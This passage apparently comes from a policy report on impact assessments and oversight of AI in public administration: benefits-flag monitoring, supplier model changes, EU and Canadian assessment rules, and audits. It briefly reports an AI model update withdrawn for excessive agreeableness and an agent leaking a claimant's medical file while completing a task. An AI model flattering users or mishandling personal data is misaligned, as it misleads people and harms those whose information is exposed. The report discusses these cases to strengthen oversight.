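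The agency should also monitor the harm itself and investigate any month with 46 or more wrongful flags. It expects 400 a year, or about 33 a month. If that rate is right, chance alone will produce a month with 46 or more only about once in four years. The count will be about three weeks late because officers have to finish checking a claim before they know that the flag was wrong.

### When the supplier changes the model

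If an agency buys access to a language model over the internet, the supplier can change the model while the agency's own software stays the same. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou (2023) asked the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 the same questions about whether numbers were prime, and accuracy fell from 84% to 51%. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made the model too agreeable. A benefits agency that used either model to summarise claimants' letters would have had a different system from one month to the next, and could not have found the cause in its own records.

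Many suppliers let customers choose a dated version that doesn't change. The agency should use one, but it will eventually have to switch when the supplier retires that version. The contract should require enough notice, say 90 days, for the agency to test the replacement. The agency can run both versions on last year's letters and have officers read the cases where the summaries differ on a fact that matters to the claim. This takes much less time than reading every case, but it won't reveal mistakes that both versions make.

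The 2023 text of Canada's directive required suppliers to deliver every released version of proprietary software to the department for safekeeping. The department could then rerun an old decision if a claimant challenged it. Rerunning a decision is hardly possible with a model that runs only on the supplier's computers. An agency that needs to do this could store a model with downloadable weights itself, or at least keep every prompt and output.

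Agents need more reassessment triggers because the language model is only one part of an agent. An agent carries out a task in several steps, for example by reading a letter, looking up a wage record and asking the claimant for a payslip. If the agency also lets it place a hold on payments, its function changes even though the model stays the same. Any new tool or permission should therefore trigger a new assessment. Tests should replay whole tasks in a copy of the agency's systems and check each action, because an agent can reach the right answer after sending a claimant's medical file to the wrong person.

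### The EU's draft template

Deployers of high-risk systems in the EU will have to follow a different updating rule. Article 27(2), reprinted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27*, requires a deployer to update its fundamental rights impact assessment if it "considers" that any of the listed elements has changed or is out of date. The article sets no schedule, so an agency that never looks at its wrongful flags may never consider that anything has changed. In "similar cases", the agency is also allowed to rely on an earlier assessment or on one by the provider, which knows little about how long that agency's claimants wait.

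On 16 November 2026, the Commission published a draft of the questionnaire that deployers will use. According to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, the AI Office wrote it with input from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights. Its questions follow the six points in Article 27(1):

- how the deployer will use the system
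- for how long and how often
- which groups of people it could affect
- what specific harm it could do to them
- how humans will oversee it
- what the deployer will do if the harm occurs, including internal governance and complaints

A draft explanatory notice covers who has to do an assessment, when, and how this duty relates to the provider's duties. Once the template is final, deployers will have to use it and send the completed form to the market surveillance authority. The Commission also plans an online version.

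The public can comment on the draft template until 15 January 2027. Deployers had until 4 December 2026 to volunteer to test it on one of their own systems. The duty begins on 2 December 2027, so the AI Office has time to make changes if the tests reveal problems. ENNHRI asked in April 2025 for meaningful public consultation while the template was being developed, and the Commission is now consulting on a finished draft.

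The six points don't include an impact level or a decision on whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A deployer could therefore describe a serious harm accurately, list a complaints address and go ahead. Mantelero warned against reducing the assessment to a questionnaire, which is easier to do with an online form. National authorities could reduce this danger by asking for the evidence behind a sample of the forms. But neither they nor the template can change what Russo Botero and Scott call the duty's "limited scope", because the Act determines who must do an assessment.

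### A year later, with twice as many wrongful flags

Suppose the benefits agency never set a monthly alarm. At its first annual review, it finds that wrongful flags have risen steadily from 33 a month to 67, a rate of 800 a year. They have delayed over 200 more people than the 400 it expected. An alarm set at 46 a month would probably have gone off in about the sixth month, after about 60 extra delays.

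The cause turns out to be a payroll company that began reporting wages by payment date instead of by the month people earned them. The model now flags mismatches where there are none. Its code and purpose have not changed, so a rule that required a review only when functions or scope changed would not have applied.

Filling in Canada's questionnaire again might not help, because the score doesn't account for the number of people affected, so the model could stay at Level II. The agency therefore needs deadlines that depend on the wrongful flags.

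| Deadline | Who acts | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Same day | The analyst who monitors the model | Tells the programme manager and an official outside the programme |
| 2 working days | The programme manager | Releases the held payments, and pays new flagged claims on time while officers check them |
| 10 working days | The data team | Finds the cause by running old claims with both kinds of wage record |
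| 20 working days | The programme manager | Writes to everyone the agency wrongly delayed and offers to cover late fees |
| 30 working days | The deputy head | Approves a corrected model with a new assessment, or leaves it off |

The programme manager should switch the model off immediately if the agency can't pay flagged claims on time, or if a wrongful flag has contributed to an eviction or a medical emergency. She should also switch it off after ten working days if nobody has found the cause. On the thirtieth day, the software should stop producing flags unless the deputy head has approved the corrected model. Any manager in the programme should be able to switch it off, but only the deputy head should be able to restart it.

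Once the EU's high-risk rules apply, a deployer with reason to think that a system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights will have to suspend it and inform the provider and the authority without undue delay (Article 26).

The agency can check claims at random while the model is off and still pay everyone on time, which would reduce the loss of money that the programme manager may object to. At the new rate, the 900 claims the model flags each year include 100 overpayments. Checking them costs $216,000 and the overpayments are worth $300,000, which leaves $84,000 before the cost of any other duties. About one claim in ten is invalid, so 900 random checks would find around 90 invalid claims.

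## What happens when these schemes are applied

The benefits agency that keeps to its deadlines is a hypothetical example, and real organisations may not do the same. There is a fair amount of evidence on whether real organisations complete the assessments, a little on whether they then put the required measures in place, and almost none on whether fewer people get hurt as a result.

### Were the forms completed?

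Canada is the easiest place to check how such a scheme is applied, because departments have to publish their Algorithmic Impact Assessments, but they have published few. According to CTV News' *Federal government used AI in hundreds of initiatives, new research database shows*, 18 were public in April 2024, while a database by the researcher Joanna Redden listed 303 automated tools in the federal government. Kaye reported 22 assessments later that year, nearly half of them from the immigration department. The Government of Canada has published more since, including one in August 2025 for face recognition in the passport programme.

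A government spokesperson told CTV News that the directive concerns uses with "direct impact on individuals or businesses", and that many federal uses of AI have none. Nobody could check this at the time, because there was no "full and complete list" of the government's AI systems, as a Treasury Board official said before the government launched a register, according to a Canadian Press report carried by Global News. The directive had applied to new systems since April 2020, so for more than five years its administrators had no complete list to compare the assessments against.

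The register came out on 28 November 2025. The Government of Canada's *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (2025) counts over 400 systems from 42 institutions. That is about twenty times the number of assessments in 2024, although the two collections cover different things.

| | Published assessments | AI register |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the system | Making or supporting decisions about clients | Anything, including translation and internal chatbots |
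| Technology | Simple rules as well as AI | AI only |
| Stage | About to launch, or already in use | In use, retired, and some still in development |
| Source of the information | A questionnaire that the department fills in | Existing records, which departments then checked |

*Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 entries on the register and found that 86.3% of the systems are for government employees. This seems to support the spokesperson's explanation. But the flagging model would be in that group too, because officers use it and claimants never see it.

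The directive covers systems that only show an official relevant information or point out something unusual, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024). Some of the staff tools on the register do this. One at Employment and Social Development Canada highlights "essential details" for officers who review applications to hire foreign workers, and one at the border agency identifies "pre-determined areas of concern" in security screening. Both look like candidates for an assessment, unless they aren't in production yet or an exemption applies.

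The comparison between registered systems and published assessments depends heavily on which systems are counted. About 39% of the 409 systems on the register are in production, and 21.4% use personal information. If these two features are unrelated, about 34 systems have both, which is much closer than 409 to the number of published assessments. This rough estimate doesn't show that departments comply, because nearly a quarter of the entries lack information about what data the system uses, and some of the published assessments may be for systems that aren't AI and so aren't on the register.

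The register also includes systems from bodies that the directive exempts, such as a Canada Revenue Agency tool for detecting fraudulent transactions. It probably omits other systems, since only 42 of the more than 200 federal departments and agencies appear. Das and colleagues see a gap between the assessment requirement and the systems on the register, and cite a study that found public assessments for only 4% of the 303 tools in the earlier database. There may well be a gap, but the 303 tools include some that never needed an assessment. The public lists can't show how many systems lack a required assessment.

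Adding a column where the department either links to each system's assessment or says why the directive doesn't apply would fix this. Outsiders could then dispute particular exemptions instead of arguing about totals.

US agencies already identify the AI uses that trigger extra duties in their annual inventories. The December 2024 inventory listed more than 1,700 uses, of which agencies had marked 227 as affecting people's rights or safety. These labels depend on the quality of the agencies' records. In 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, examined the inventories of 20 agencies and found that only five gave comprehensive information on every use. Both counts predate the April 2026 deadline for the current memorandum's minimum practices, so they don't show how many agencies now follow or waive those practices.

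### Did the measures follow?

A department can fill in its questionnaire correctly and still never train its officers. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat evidently saw this problem in 2024, when one goal of its review was to "increase and verify departmental compliance". It proposed that senior officials send it a report before each launch, and that it publish a yearly summary of these reports. The summaries would be valuable, but they would rely on figures from the officials whose compliance is in question.

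Peer review should be the easiest measure for outsiders to check, because departments must publish the report or a summary. The catalogue entry for the passport system lists "Peer Review" as a keyword, and the review of the immigration department's visa triage system is also public. The closest real counterpart to the flagging model is a Veterans Affairs Canada system that supports decisions on disability benefits. The Government of Canada published its assessment in January 2024, but the entry's keywords don't include peer review. The system may have been at Level I, which requires no review, or the review may be somewhere else, or there may not be one. A reader has to open the assessment to find the level, then search for the review separately.

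The government has known about the weakness in this part of the scheme since at least the review that led to the 2023 amendment. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*, written for that review, lists peer review and the timing of the assessments' release among the directive's challenges.

The most detailed evidence on whether mitigation measures follow an assessment comes from the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026). Ontario doesn't sort systems into impact levels, but its AI directive requires a risk assessment for every system. The report examined how the province chose suppliers of AI scribes, which listen to medical appointments and write the notes. The province approved 20 suppliers. Five of them had not submitted the required assessments of security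 threats and privacy, and 11 had submitted no independent audit report or security certificate. During the selection, the evaluators had found that most of the approved products made mistakes in their notes, including invented information.

This failure is more serious than a missing form because the evaluators ran the test and found the harm it was meant to detect, yet the approvals went ahead. A schedule of duties should therefore state which results block approval. In Ontario, a rule against approving suppliers without a privacy assessment would have delayed five contracts until the paperwork arrived, and a maximum error rate for the notes might have stopped more.

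The Auditor General of Ontario found similar gaps elsewhere. The province's directive requires tests on representative data, but the supplier's test of a face recognition service for online identity checks used a sample that was too small and didn't reflect Ontario's population. By August 2025, only 1,800 of 55,000 public servants had completed an optional course on responsible use of AI. The ministry in charge had not decided who would follow up on AI projects after they were endorsed, or when. Auditors tend to choose subjects where they expect trouble, so other Ontario systems may be in better shape. Still, these findings rest on internal records, and Canada's federal scheme has had no comparable public test.

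The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems have not begun, so European evidence mostly describes practice before they apply. For *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence*, the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (2025) interviewed people who develop, use or study such systems in asylum, education, employment, policing and public benefits. Many didn't know how to systematically assess or reduce risks to fundamental rights. They paid most attention to data protection and some to discrimination, but often overlooked other rights. Their safeguards varied widely, and they relied heavily on human oversight, which the agency considers insufficient by itself.

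Interviews can't show how common these habits are, but people who agree to talk to a human rights agency are probably more careful than average, so typical practice could be worse. A benefits agency with the same habits would encrypt its claimants' files, perhaps compare error rates for men and women, and never consider how a late payment affects someone's right to social security.

The Dutch government tested its fundamental rights and algorithms impact assessment (FRAIA) in 15 pilots. The Government of the Netherlands (2024) recommends that municipalities using the same algorithm coordinate their assessments, and that the FRAIA's relationship to the other impact, risk and conformity assessments an organisation may have to do be clarified. Both changes would save effort that staff could put into the safeguards. The pilots examined whether organisations could carry out the assessment, not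 whether they acted on it.

Researchers have only begun to study what organisations do with the results of impact assessments. Young and Kneese (2025), in *The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, describe a community-based assessment of a computer vision pilot in San José, California. A front-page newspaper article revealed the pilot while it was still under way. Young and Kneese consider an organisation's response to the evidence the most important question about an assessment, and ask what resources an assessment takes and who pays. Researchers can learn from cases like this one why an organisation did or didn't change course, but they can't easily separate the effect of an assessment from that of press coverage.

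The best data on private companies still come from New York, where students found bias audits on the websites of only 18 of 391 employers.

### Were people harmed less?

No study seems to have compared the harm people suffer under a graduated scheme with the harm they would suffer without one. The closest evidence is about single safeguards. Amsterdam found faults in its welfare model during a pilot and shelved the model, which presumably spared some applicants a needless investigation. But those applicants went back to the old process, which also makes mistakes. In Gujarat, factories polluted less when their auditors were independent, but pollution is much easier to measure than the effects of a late payment.

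The scheme as a whole is hard to study. A researcher might compare Canadian systems that scored just below a boundary with those just above it, assuming the two groups differ only in their duties. But so few assessments exist that only a handful could be near any one boundary. Departments can also see their running score, so the systems just below a boundary may belong to the teams that tried hardest to score below it.

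Canada had a better opportunity to compare results in April 2023, when it gave existing systems a year to meet new requirements. Departments could have counted complaints and overrides before and after the change, but the directive did not yet require them to keep such records. That requirement was not proposed until 2024.

Testing a single duty inside one agency is more realistic. Suppose the benefits agency has 20 offices and introduces the thirty-minute review of flags in ten randomly chosen offices. Without the review, each group of ten would wrongly delay about 200 people a year. If the review reduced this to 150 in its group, a comparison after one year would detect the difference about three times out of four, provided the offices are otherwise similar. The test would cost very little because the agency already counts wrongful flags.

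Claimants at the other ten offices would go without the review for a year. This is easier to defend because the agency doesn't know whether the review works, and the alternative is to spend $60 an hour indefinitely on something that may do nothing. The rule-maker would have to allow such trials explicitly, since the schedule would otherwise require the review at every office from the first day.

### Do assessments measure the harm?

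Researchers also know little about harm because assessments often record something else. In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability*, Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2021) examine the history of impact assessment in other fields. They argue that a harm is what a person goes through, while an "impact" is a stand-in that people construct so that an organisation can evaluate it. They warn that organisations will define impacts as figures they find easy to understand, however far these are from anyone's experience.

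In an example from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, a company might require that its face recognition model's accuracy differ by no more than 10% between young Black women and older white men. The company can use this to check whether its customers get equal service, but not to learn what repeated misidentification does to a person, or even how much money she loses because of it.

For the flagging model, the convenient figure is 400 wrongful flags a year, because the agency already records it. Each wrongful flag counts the same, whether the claimant has savings to fall back on or loses her flat. If the agency cut the number to 300 by fixing only the simplest errors, its report would look much better, but people with complicated claims, who wait longest, would gain nothing.

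This criticism applies only partly to Canada's questionnaire, which includes direct questions about effects on health, rights and economic interests. But the answers are the department's own estimates, and just over half of the risk points come from questions about the data, system and algorithm, whose answers staff can look up without speaking to a client.

Written answers can also shift the focus away from clients. In its assessment of the Machine Learning Workload project, Employment and Social Development Canada had to explain how it would keep the system focused on its clients' needs. Its answer starts with the importance of strictly following the Treasury Board's rules for automated systems. Those rules require departments to complete the questionnaire, so the department was partly citing its completion of the questionnaire as a safeguard.

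The register is a clearer case. In its *National Action Plan on Open Government Commitment*, the government promised a register with information on how models were trained, how departments assure quality, and how they find and reduce bias. But the official indicator of progress was publishing a first version from existing data. The government did so on time and marked the milestone complete. The fields Das and colleagues list include each system's vendor, capabilities and intended results, but none cover bias or quality assurance. However, the Government of Canada (2025) describes this version as a way to gather feedback and plans to replace it.

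Das and colleagues also looked at how the entries deal with mistakes. Some openly describe a system as a pilot or an experiment. Others stress a system's accuracy or speed, even for tasks that software often gets wrong, such as checking identity documents. Still others don't mention errors. The border agency's name-matching tool, which helps flag high-risk travellers, draws on 28 banks of personal information, more than any other system on the register. Its entry includes almost nothing about how officers interpret a match.

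This study is limited because it covers descriptions of systems rather than the systems themselves, and because sorting the entries involved a good deal of interpretation. The border agency may train its officers very well, but a traveller whom the tool wrongly flags can't find out about that training from the register, or learn what to do about the error.

Metcalf and colleagues want organisations to keep using impacts but to bring them as close as possible to the actual harm, which they think requires the people affected as well as several kinds of experts. The benefits agency could do this cheaply. Each year it could phone 50 randomly chosen claimants it had wrongly delayed and ask whether they had missed rent, borrowed money or gone without medicine. At half an hour each, the calls would cost $1,500. If five of the 50 had missed rent, the agency could estimate that about 40 of the 400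 had. The true number might be anywhere from about 15 to 85, but even 15 households behind on their rent would mean more to the approving official than an error rate of 1%.

Defenders of assessments can reply that a poor stand-in is still useful if it makes a team change its design early or leaves a record that others can use. There is fairly good evidence that the record is useful. Immigration lawyers rely on the published assessments, journalists could compare the number of assessments with the number of tools, and anyone can see that Employment and Social Development Canada placed two very similar projects at different levels. All of these uses depend on the assessments being public.

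The evidence for early changes is much thinner. The Scottish Government's *Impact assessment in governments* reviews research on older kinds of assessment, such as those for health and new regulations. Several studies criticised the assessments for coming after the key decisions, though few recorded the actual timing. Some health assessments weren't finished in time to reach the decision-makers. One study found that starting early and using outside consultants was particularly helpful for understanding causes and effects.

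Canadian departments publish only the second of their two questionnaires, so outsiders can't see the best evidence on whether assessments change designs. If departments published both, outsiders could see whether a team had dropped a database, added an appeal route or merely changed an answer from "high impact" to "moderate impact".
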